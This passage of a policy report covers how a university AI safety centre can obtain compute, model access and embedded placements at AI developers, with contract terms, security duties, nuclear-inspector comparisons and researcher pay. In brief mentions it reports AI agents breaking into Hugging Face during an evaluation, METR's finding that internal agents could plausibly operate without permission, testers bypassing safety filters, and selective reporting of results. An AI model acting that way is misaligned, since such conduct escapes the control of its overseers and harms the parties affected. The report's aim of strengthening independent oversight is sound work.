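| Nebius, September 2026 | $3.85 | $123,200 | $246,400 |
| Nebius, October 2026 | $4.50 | $144,000 | $288,000 |

These figures are estimates rather than the team's actual bill, and they exclude salaries and storage. A university centre could still afford this experiment, since the full cost at the October price is about what CRAIG's members spend on research in a year.

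A centre that rents also risks rising prices. An H100 cost just under $2 an hour in January, and a director who budgeted at that price could buy only about two thirds of the planned hours by August. Rents for newer chips may have risen faster, although the indices disagree. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that show rents for Nvidia's B200 up 120 per cent since January. iXBT's prices for the same chip rose from just under $5 in January to at most $5.80 in August, an increase of less than 20 per cent. A director should get a written quote and keep some money in reserve.

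### The gap between universities and companies

Academics have long worked with very little compute. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) showed that four chips could train a model with a billion weights in 18 days. The model's original developers had used 64 chips for three days. The result was encouraging for universities, as the paper said, but a model of that size was already small at the time.

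The companies have since pulled much further ahead. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the company expects more than ten gigawatts in 2027. Its 2025 capacity was about 380 times the roughly five megawatts used by Isambard-AI, the University of Bristol machine that became Britain's most powerful supercomputer that year. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is equivalent to spending Empire AI's roughly $500 million in under four days.

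American officials do not expect to close the gap. FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda* reports that Ellen Zegura, who leads computer science at the National Science Foundation, said the agency will be "priced out" of the very highest end. She wants researchers to have good access to the next level down, close enough to the top that they can take a new idea further if it works. That seems a sensible goal for a safety centre too.

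These comparisons make the companies' safety research look better resourced than it is, because most of their compute goes to other work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic that about 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety. If research used half of the $5.56 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, safety's share would be about $167 million for the quarter, still several times the total budget of the UK's Alignment Project.

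The 6 per cent figure is a weak estimate. It covers one week, and Anthropic relied on best-effort labels to decide which work counted as safety. The company plans its compute as a single pool and does not normally account for it by task, so an auditor would have little to check the labels against. Safety work is also hard to label, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. A company that wanted a higher figure could relabel some of that work as safety without giving safety research any more compute.

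There is also no agreed standard to compare the figure with. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to controlling far more capable AI, and a group of prominent scientists has called for at least a third of research budgets to go to safety and ethics. In Gan's own model, tripling safety's share of all compute, from 5 to about 15 per cent, cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent. But Gan took the 75 per cent from another group's scenario and assumed how much safety knowledge extra compute would produce, so the result is not a forecast, though it is a reason to want better measurements.

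### Where to get compute

A centre can choose among several suppliers. The delays below are rough estimates.

| Source | Cost to the centre | Delay | Security | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company credits | Little or nothing | Days to weeks | The company may be able to log every question | The company |
| US National AI Research Resource | Usually free | Months | Many users share the machines | Congress, the agency or a contributing company |
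| UK AI Research Resource | Usually free | Weeks to months | Many users share the machines | The UK government |
| Empire AI | Through a member university | Depends on the queue | Member universities share the machines | Its board or the state |
| Commercial rental | About $3 to $4.50 per H100-hour | Days, if chips are available | Depends on the contract | The supplier, when the contract ends |
| The centre's own cluster | Millions of dollars, plus power and staff | Six months to two years | Best, if the centre can pay experts to run it | The host |

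Credits for using a company's models are the only item in the table that a centre can't replace with chips. But a centre can buy access at the list price instead. This costs more and makes the centre much less dependent on the company's generosity, although the company can still close the account.

The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024 and combines computing from government and more than 25 private partners. It has supported over 800 projects, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation announced an operations centre for the programme, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, but Congress had still not made the programme permanent.

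The US National Science Foundation is offering $100 million for up to ten state and regional computing hubs, or an average of $10 million each if it funds all ten. This money is for coordination, staff and training, so universities, states, companies and donors would have to supply most of the chips. A safety research centre seeking an alternative to its sponsors' compute could therefore find that the same sponsors support the hub.

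Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 chips broadly comparable to the H100. In principle, the whole machine could complete the two training runs priced above in about six hours. Public machines are large enough for this kind of work, but getting time on them is difficult because a safety centre competes with researchers from every other science.

New York's researchers face the same competition. *Empire AI Newsletter, June 2026* (Keshav, 2026) gives four examples of work on the state's machine. Three are about proteins or batteries, and one is about giving people more control over what language models write. The new centre at Binghamton should ask for a guaranteed share of the machine, especially since the other users were there first.

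An owned cluster offers the most control but pays for itself slowly. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reported a price of 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server in China, where the highest monthly rent for one was 85,000 yuan. At that rent, a buyer would need 40 months to recover the price, even if the server was never idle and electricity was free. This is a single quote from an unusual market, so it is weak evidence about prices in Britain or America. Older chips have held their value well in 2026, which strengthens the case for buying. The centre would still need engineers to run the cluster, and few centres have enough steady work to keep one in use.

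*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that it is much easier to deny people access to chips than to data or trained models. Whoever controls the chips can cut off a centre's access to them, but nobody can take back an open model that the centre has already downloaded. A new centre would do well to keep its own copies of open models, rent chips for urgent work and apply for public computing for large projects. It could then use a company's credits mainly to study that company's own models. If the company withdrew, the centre would lose some of its studies but would keep operating.

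### Company programmes and government agreements

Companies' standard programmes for researchers are mostly small. In 2025 OpenAI's offered up to $1,000 in credits, enough for a student's experiment through an ordinary interface. Larger schemes, such as the $50,000 grants from Thinking Machines Lab, also provide credits rather than access to unreleased models. Researchers usually have to negotiate deeper access privately. Five developers have given METR access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but a new centre without METR's reputation could not expect the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* confirms that outside access still depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to questions and answers.

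Governments have had more success in obtaining access to models. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested Google DeepMind's most capable models since November 2023, and the two signed a wider research agreement in December 2025. Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the company would share proprietary models, data and ideas, and that the two would publish joint reports. The research covers monitoring chains of thought, the emotional effects of AI on people, and simulated economic tasks.

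The announcement does not specify how many models the institute will have, for how long, who approves a study or what happens in a dispute. Such memorandums are normally statements of intent, so the institute probably could not go to court if Google DeepMind changed its mind. The institute's status did not guarantee it enough time either, as it was one of the testers that had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

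The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. Both governments' testers have since had some unusually deep access. In 2025 Anthropic let them try successive prototypes of the filters that block dangerous requests. They found a general way round the filters, which led Anthropic to redesign part of the system. A company has good reason to welcome findings like that, since it can fix the problem before anyone else hears of it, but it would have less reason to welcome a finding that its whole approach to training makes models deceptive.

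University centres cannot offer classified knowledge or a government's protection, but they could sometimes test models through a government that has access. A centre might write a test and ask the UK institute to run it on an unreleased model. A developer could also run the centre's test itself, without giving the researchers access to the model. In that case the centre should see every run, because the developer could otherwise return only the flattering results.

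### Security duties

Deeper access could do more harm if someone stole or misused it. A tester with fine-tuning rights may learn how to remove a model's safeguards. Even the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words can reveal something about its size and design. A centre that studies several companies could also accidentally pass trade secrets between them, because its researchers remember what they saw.

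Companies have recent reasons to worry about giving outsiders access to their models. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained a key to its interface and used models without authorisation, including the very capable Mythos Preview. This access remained possible for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. People at academic centres often share passwords, and the centres host visitors and have students who leave every summer, so a company might reasonably expect them to be no safer than those contractors.

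Charnock and colleagues believe companies can manage most of the risk with methods from other industries. Researchers can study a model's internal activity through a special interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. The company can also issue temporary accounts, record what each person does, and keep the most sensitive documents in a reading room. More advanced methods would let testers experiment on a model without seeing it, but these are still too slow or awkward for large models.

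They may be slightly too optimistic. They reason that, because companies already volunteer for outside assessments, the benefits of deeper access might outweigh the costs. But most companies have volunteered for the shallow kind, which is much less risky. The practical measures are still sound, and the centre should pay for some of them itself. For ordinary access, it needs little more than individual accounts and a rule against sharing keys. For white-box access, it should expect to need:

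- a locked room and computers that do not connect to the university's network
- background checks on the people with access
- a named security officer
- a promise to report any breach within a day or so

US export rules generally exempt research that a university is free to publish, but an American university can lose the exemption if it accepts limits on publication or on who may take part. It might then need a government licence before some foreign students could join the project. Many of the best doctoral students in AI come from abroad, so a centre should ask the university's export control office about such limits before it signs an agreement.

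### Contract terms that protect access

Four contract terms make it harder for a developer to use access to pressure the centre. Developers have reasonable objections to all four, so the centre should prepare compromises before negotiating.

A centre should first ask for a fixed quota for several years, set in chip-hours or tokens rather than dollars, because the price of compute can change quickly. A million dollars bought about 260,000 H100-hours from Nebius in September 2026 but only 222,000 in October. Developers are short of chips themselves, so an hour promised to a centre is an hour they can't sell or use for their own research. Anthropic told investors that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, and Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than capacity. But a centre would need only a tiny share of a developer's compute. The project priced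 above would cost $144,000 at Nebius's rate, less than a 30,000th of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. The centre could also agree to run its large jobs at night or whenever demand is low.

The next term is a notice period before the company withdraws access, ideally a year. Companies want the right to cut off access at once if a key leaks or a model proves more dangerous than they thought, and they should have it. The contract can allow immediate suspension for a short list of security reasons and require the company to give its reason in writing. An independent person whom both sides chose in advance could then review the decision within two weeks, and the centre would get back any lost time. The full notice period would apply to withdrawal for any other reason, including a change of strategy.

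The centre should also refuse to let the company approve individual projects, because researchers will avoid proposing projects that the company might reject. Developers worry that a project might produce instructions for a weapon, expose a trade secret or take up too much of their engineers' time. They can address most of these concerns at the start by agreeing with the centre on what kinds of work it may do and who may do it. For a few hazardous subjects, such as biology, the company could have ten working days to object, and only on safety grounds. If it didn't object in that time, the project would go ahead.

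Safety researchers need legal protection for good-faith testing because they often do things that a company's terms of use forbid, such as bypassing a model's safeguards to get dangerous answers. The company could close their accounts, sue them for breach of contract or, in some cases, accuse them of a crime under computer misuse laws. The US Justice Department has said since 2022 that it will not prosecute good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. It is also unclear whether some safety research, such as a study of deception, counts as security research.

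*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Companies object that an attacker could claim to be a researcher, and that they often can't tell attackers from researchers by their questions alone. This objection is serious when the promise is made to everyone, but much weaker when the company has signed a contract with a centre and knows the name of everyone involved.

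The clause should state that the company authorises the testing, because computer misuse laws often depend on whether the owner gave permission. It should cover students and former staff as well as the university. In return, the researchers would promise to avoid customers' data, stop if they reached it by accident, and report serious flaws quickly.

A developer cannot waive other people's legal rights, however. If a university had run the evaluation in which agents broke into Hugging Face, permission from OpenAI would not have protected it from Hugging Face's legal claims. A centre that studies AI agents should keep them off the open internet unless the experiment requires it, and should check that the university's insurance covers any damage an agent causes if it gets out.

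## Placing outside researchers inside a company

A centre that wants to study how a company trains and uses a model can send embedded researchers, because even extensive remote access lets researchers study only the model itself. Embedded researchers work inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff, but still answer to the centre.

### When embedding is worth the cost

Embedding is easiest to justify when a question concerns a company's internal practice, an unreleased model or the company's records of an incident. Being on site helped in the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, researchers from METR and Redwood Research visited OpenAI three times and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If OpenAI had emailed them the first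 set instead, they would have had fewer chances to find out what was missing.

Investigators on site can also look for causes. METR proposes investigating incidents by reading the transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This could show whether a failure was isolated or part of a wider problem.

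A centre that places researchers inside a company mainly gives up their time. Apollo Research is sending six researchers to OpenAI for four months, or two years of one person's work, not counting the time spent negotiating the contract and arguing over redactions. A centre with 30 researchers that did the same would lose a fifth of them for a third of the year.

Outside researchers can often review a company's work from documents alone. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it objected to the size of a staff survey, the framing of its questions and the conclusions Anthropic drew from it, all of which a reviewer can judge from documents. A centre should therefore ask for the documents first, and send people only if the documents leave an important question open.

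### METR's placement and its Frontier Risk Report

Early in 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks working with some of the internal systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its AI agents, according to METR's *Updates*. A member of Anthropic's staff had suggested the idea. Anthropic received the resulting 26-page report, while only some of METR's staff received a redacted copy (METR, 2026). METR published more detailed findings that May.

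Colleagues who can't read the whole report can't properly check it, so a research centre should arrange for at least one senior colleague to see everything. For a similar exercise at OpenAI, which METR reported in October, METR and Redwood Research each sent one person for three weeks, so each visitor had another outside researcher there.

METR's Frontier Risk Report covered four companies at once, and its process did not depend on placing staff in all of them. It had five steps:

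1. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.
2. Each company gave METR non-public evidence about its models' abilities, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was making progress.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its confidential information METR could disclose.
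5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication.

The companies could comment on the draft but had no right to approve it. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, some of which had required METR to submit reports for approval. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start operating without permission on a small scale, but could not make such an operation very hard to stop.

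METR acknowledged weaknesses in the process. Until a company had approved the use of its confidential information, it could leave without public notice, so readers could not have known if a fifth company had started and dropped out. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

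It admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced the process and smaller decisions. A centre is likely to make similar choices whenever it is the more dependent partner.

### The September pledges and what followed

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower progress in AI. He promised to give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access", according to ETV Bharat. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied that his company would "do the same". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed in the right direction, but his reply did not include a similar promise.

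Turning the pledges into contracts was harder. Amodei had said evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", but on 5 October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic said the Reuters report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of evaluators' reports.

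By late November the results were as follows:

| Outside body | Company | What they had arranged |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people at work since October, with access like an employee's |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Named in September as the first embedded evaluator, with access and reporting terms unsettled in October |
| Hugging Face | Anthropic | Early discussions only, as of October |
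| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Agreement for six people to spend four months on site |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Agreement for six weeks on site, and an intention to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 |
| METR | OpenAI | Agreement to assess one large training run, and a preliminary agreement on a second project |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Agreement to embed researchers who study the internal workings of models |

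Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, but only on a narrow review of one chapter of its August risk report.

Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to keeping its promise. METR's team has company computers, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's agreements are for short projects on agreed subjects, which is reasonable for a first attempt but less than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied to critics that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

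Even very good access may produce little that the public can read. Three weeks after Anthropic announced METR's new access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

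Readers therefore have to rely largely on METR's judgement. This may be a fair exchange for an assessor, whose main job is to say how worried people should be. A research centre loses more, because other scientists can't repeat or build on work they can't see. It should choose embedded projects that will also produce something it can share, such as a new measurement method that works on open models.

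### Employer

An embedding agreement should state in its first clause who employs the researcher. A company may dislike having someone in its offices whom it can't discipline. The centre worries that after months of working beside the company's managers, she will begin to treat them as her own.

The centre or its host should employ the outside researcher, set her tasks and judge her work, while she follows the company's security rules. If she breaks a rule, the company can suspend her access, but only her employer can discipline her. The agreement should also say that the company does not own the methods she brings or develops, because technology companies usually claim ownership of such methods in their staff contracts.

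The employer needs some independence too. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture, for example, has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. A university could have the same problem if it was negotiating a large contract for its students to use the developer's chatbot. A centre should find out about such deals before it sends anyone.

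### Selection and removal

Companies fear an outsider will be careless or take what she learns to a rival. Reuters reports that companies have discussed having employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The centre fears the company will accept only friendly researchers and remove anyone who finds something embarrassing.

As a workable compromise, the centre could choose the team and the company could have ten working days to object. The company could object only on grounds listed in the contract, such as a failed background check or a recent job at a competitor. It would give the centre its reasons in writing, and the centre would publish the number of objections without naming anyone. The company could then keep out a real security risk, but it would have to justify rejecting half the team.

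The company should be able to suspend a visiting researcher's access at once if it suspects a leak, subject to the same two-week independent review as a suspension of model access. The centre should send at least two people so that the project doesn't stop if one loses access.

### Scope

OpenAI's agreement with METR covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can examine earlier versions of the model, records of its behaviour and the monitoring logs. Mowshowitz notes that METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreement's scope is narrower than METR proposed. He adds that none of OpenAI's four projects involves checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

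A company has good reasons to limit what outside researchers can study. Researchers with no fixed subject could take up a great deal of its engineers' time, and every new topic exposes more secrets. But a narrow scope can keep the researchers from investigating a problem. If they were studying one training run and found signs that a similar fault had caused an incident elsewhere, they would have to ask permission to follow it up.

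It helps to define the scope as a question, such as "Did training make this model more likely to deceive its users?", instead of a list of files, because researchers are then entitled to any record that bears on the answer. The centre could also reserve a fifth of the team's time for things it did not expect, which in a project like Apollo's would be nearly five months of one person's work. The company could refuse a particular request, but the centre could publicly report the refusal.

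### Systems, meetings and staff

Anthropic and OpenAI handle this clause quite differently. Anthropic lets its staff talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture (how the models are designed). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic will generally try to share even architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes are high enough.

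At OpenAI, Apollo's team may talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, but they can ask OpenAI to add people to the list. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages on Slack. She said conversations with employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

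If outside researchers could read every Slack channel, employees might become less candid with each other and move their most useful discussions to private chats. A company could reasonably open only the channels on training, safety tests, deployment and incidents, and keep most others closed. Researchers should also be able to attend the meetings where managers decide whether to deploy a model, because the minutes may leave out objections.

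Company staff who talk to outside researchers also need protection. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and frightened employees will tell outside researchers less, whatever the real reason for the dismissals.

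METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). The company should go further and give all its employees a written list of subjects they may discuss with the embedded team, and promise not to punish anyone for discussing them. The list would also protect the company, because employees would know which subjects to avoid.

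### Confidentiality

Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from evaluators partly because they may also work for other developers. METR's embedded team works in isolation for much the same reason. Even METR researchers working with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing.

Companies also have to consider the centre's security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems. It believes they got no sensitive information. If the embedded team works only on the company's computers, a break-in at the centre will expose much less.

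Under strict isolation, the team can't ask colleagues at the centre for help, and people who come back may be unable to work on related projects for fear of using a secret. The agreement could let two or three named colleagues at the centre read everything under the same terms as the team. It should also say how long each duty of secrecy lasts. Two years might be enough for a training method, because rivals will often have found it independently by then, but customer data and instructions for weapons should stay secret permanently.

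The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include "cool off periods" for assessors. A short break before an assessor works inside a rival company is fair, but the contract should let her study the rival's public models during the break. A university should be especially careful about embedding doctoral students, who need to publish a thesis and could lose years of work to a redaction.

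### Reporting upwards and outwards

An embedded researcher needs the right to report findings to senior managers and the board, and also to regulators and the public. If she finds that a team has been ignoring warnings about a model's behaviour, and can report this only to the head of that team, the finding may never reach anyone with a reason to act on it.

Companies worry that an embedded researcher will misunderstand something she hears at lunch and publish it as fact. OpenAI addresses this through a process called attestation, under which Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is a sensible protection against gossip, but it works badly for subjects that leave no written record,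 such as pressure from a manager to finish a safety test early, because the company could decline to confirm them.

For those subjects, the contract could accept matching accounts from two employees, interviewed separately and in private, as enough evidence. For urgent dangers, it could require the researcher to tell the company's head of safety within a day and, if the danger remained after a week, to go directly to the board's safety committee. This would give the company a chance to fix the problem and prevent any manager from keeping it from the board.

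The researcher should also be free to go to a regulator at any time, without asking the company or the centre. Companies may resist this clause because a regulator might act on a mistaken report. They could ask her to send them a copy of any report she makes at the same time, unless the regulator tells her not to.

### Exit

METR let companies withdraw from its Frontier Risk Report without public disclosure because it wanted them to join. That was probably reasonable for a first attempt, but it would be a bad term for a long placement. A company that learned of a damaging finding could end the arrangement before publication, and the public would never know that the researchers had been there.

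Companies reasonably fear that people will treat the end of any placement as an admission of guilt, even if the cause is a change of offices or a shortage of staff. The agreement could require 60 days' notice from either side and a short public statement that the placement has ended, to which each side could add its reasons. The researchers would use the notice period to finish their analysis, and could report any existing findings on the usual terms.

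The company won't want researchers to leave with notes that contain its secrets, but the centre may need those notes to defend its findings years later, perhaps in court. An outside lawyer could keep a sealed copy and open it only if someone disputed the findings.

### What resident inspectors can teach

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission provides a much older model. It began placing resident inspectors at nuclear power plants in 1978 and extended the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A site normally has at least two inspectors. Federal rules require the owner to give them an office and the same immediate access as its regular employees, and forbid staff to warn each other that an inspector is coming. Workers may speak to inspectors in private, and the owner may not punish them for raising a safety concern.

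These rules settle most of the clauses above in the inspectors' favour. The commission chooses and employs the inspectors and decides what they look at. The owner can't cancel the arrangement or remove inspectors for an unwelcome finding.

Even so, inspectors based on site can fail to recognise a serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The commission's inspectors had known about some warning signs but had not understood how serious they were. This problem is harder for AI researchers. METR says that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

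Anthropic compares its evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of practice, while six evaluators will spend most of their capacity just keeping up with the documents.

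Six embedded researchers can't audit a whole AI company, and their small number is only part of the reason. A nuclear plant with several hundred workers may have only two resident inspectors. They can manage because the plant changes slowly, its licence sets out in detail how it must operate, and the regulator can send specialists when they find something odd. An AI developer may change its training methods several times a year, and no agreed standard defines a safe training run. A small embedded team therefore needs a narrow question and colleagues at the centre who can help.

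The largest difference is legal power. The commission can fine a plant's owner or order the plant to shut down, while an embedded researcher can rely only on her contract and any attention her report attracts. An inspector also has little reason to fear that her agency will lose access if she writes a harsh report, a fear that affected METR's choices.

Rotation is easier to copy. The nuclear commission normally limits an inspector to seven years at one site, so that she doesn't become too friendly with the people she inspects. Banking regulators have had the same problem. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review from David Beim of Columbia University, who found in 2009 that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

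A seven-year limit on placements would be far too long in AI, because a researcher may come to depend on her hosts for explanations within months. A one-year limit is probably better, with half the team replaced every six months so that someone always knows where to find things. If a placement lasts only a few weeks, the centre can send different people next time.

Rotation usually means moving an inspector to another site, which AI companies fear. A researcher who went straight from OpenAI to Anthropic would take one company's secrets to the other. She should return to the centre instead, where she could train her replacement and check the new team's reports under the confidentiality agreement she has already signed.

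## Managing pay, careers and conflicts of interest

A researcher who returns to her centre after a placement at an AI developer usually earns less than the people she worked with there. She may also have made friends at the company and hope to work there one day. These pressures affect honest people too, so a centre should have rules for handling them before a problem arises.

### What the jobs pay

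In May 2026 OpenAI offered a safety researcher $295,000 to $445,000 a year, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. METR has advertised research jobs at $250,000 to $450,000, with more for exceptional candidates. The university figures below are rough estimates for US computer science.

| Job | Yearly salary | Company shares |
|---|---|---|
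| Postdoctoral researcher | $65,000–$90,000 | None |
| Assistant professor | $120,000–$180,000 | None |
| Full professor | $180,000–$300,000 | None |
| Researcher at METR | $250,000–$450,000 | None |
| Safety researcher at OpenAI | $295,000–$445,000 | Usually, on top of salary |

METR nearly matches OpenAI on salary, and its *Careers* page describes its base pay as competitive with top AI labs, but as a non-profit it has no shares to offer. OpenAI has offered more stock than its competitors, let new employees claim theirs sooner and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* (2026). A $1.5 million bonus is more than three years' salary at the top of METR's advertised range.

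A few offers are far larger. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*). One year of that would pay about 139 METR researchers at $450,000 each, roughly four times METR's whole staff.

High salaries have not solved METR's recruitment problem. Beth Barnes, its founder, told Business Insider in mid-2026 that METR could raise enough money to become many times larger but couldn't find the people. It had 35 staff at the time and was offering up to $503,000 a year, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Barnes blames a shortage of qualified researchers. There may instead be enough of them, but they prefer jobs at companies that offer shares. We can't tell from METR's experience which explanation is right.

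AI models can't fill the gap yet. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A university centre will rarely be able to match METR's pay. A salary budget of $1.5 million a year would cover 20 postdocs at $75,000 each, or four METR researchers at $350,000. The centre probably still needs a few highly paid engineers, because large experiments depend on them. It could hire them on a separate pay scale, as universities already do for medical staff, and rely on tenure and freedom to publish to attract professors.

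### Job prospects, friendships and promotion

The prospect of a job at the developer may influence a researcher more than her current salary. A postdoc's contract often lasts only two or three years, and the developer she studies could well be her next employer. Togelius and Yannakakis write that it is easiest to be a rebel at the start of a career or after tenure, when a researcher has little to lose. An assistant professor is between those two stages, and she may also need the developer's goodwill to keep using the model she studies.

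Friendships are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some company staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure and argues that METR would probably have to stop assessing Anthropic if it followed the rules for accountants. For example, an accountant generally can't audit someone she has lived with or dated.

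That standard is reasonable for partners and housemates, but a centre that excluded everyone with friends at a developer would have trouble hiring anyone experienced. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before starting METR, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. A centre can at least rent its own offices and ask people to stay out of any study that evaluates the work of a partner, relative or close friend.

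Academic promotion discourages researchers from doing confidential work. Anthropic, for example, redacted the whole analysis of bottlenecks from METR's October study, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. An assistant professor who had written that analysis would have little to show a promotion committee.

The available evidence suggests that career worries are mild for most researchers and severe for a few. Bo and colleagues asked 93 researchers what stopped them from doing studies with human participants. On a scale from 0 to 4, the effect on their careers averaged 0.93, while lack of time averaged 2.6. In interviews, however, some described strong pressure, and junior researchers had the most trouble. The survey did not cover confidential work. The career penalty there is probably greater because the work may not lead to a paper.

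### Academics who leave for companies

Companies have been hiring a growing share of AI academics for two decades. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reported that 21 per cent of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2004 and almost 70 per cent in 2020, and that companies' hiring of AI professors had risen eightfold since 2006. A new centre would hope to recruit highly cited scholars about five years into their careers. Departures were especially common in this group, according to a 2025 paper cited in Briefly's *Why sky-high pay for AI researchers is bad*, an extract from Sanders and Schneier's article.

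The best evidence of harm to students comes from Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin's *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024). They looked at North American universities that lost AI professors to companies between 2004 and 2018. Students from those universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them, and the effect was significant when tenured professors left. Gofman and Jin checked whether local shocks could explain this and thought it unlikely. But start-ups are a narrow measure of education, and the study is a poor guide to what happens to safety research when a professor leaves.

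Departures can damage research more directly. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) points out that research programmes depend on trust and on knowledge that teams build over long periods, so frequent exits interrupt projects even at the companies. A university group is more fragile, because one professor may supervise all its students.

Some people move from AI developers to universities. Azalia Mirhoseini, for example, worked on Claude's reliability at Anthropic and is now on the faculty at Stanford. The Stanford Center for AI Safety presents its former Anthropic researchers as a reason for companies to join.

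It also promotes its courses as a pipeline of researchers, many of them "available for industry recruiting". This suits students who want company jobs, but a centre that studies its own members should keep the students working on those studies out of any recruitment programme until they have finished.

### The dispute over dual affiliation

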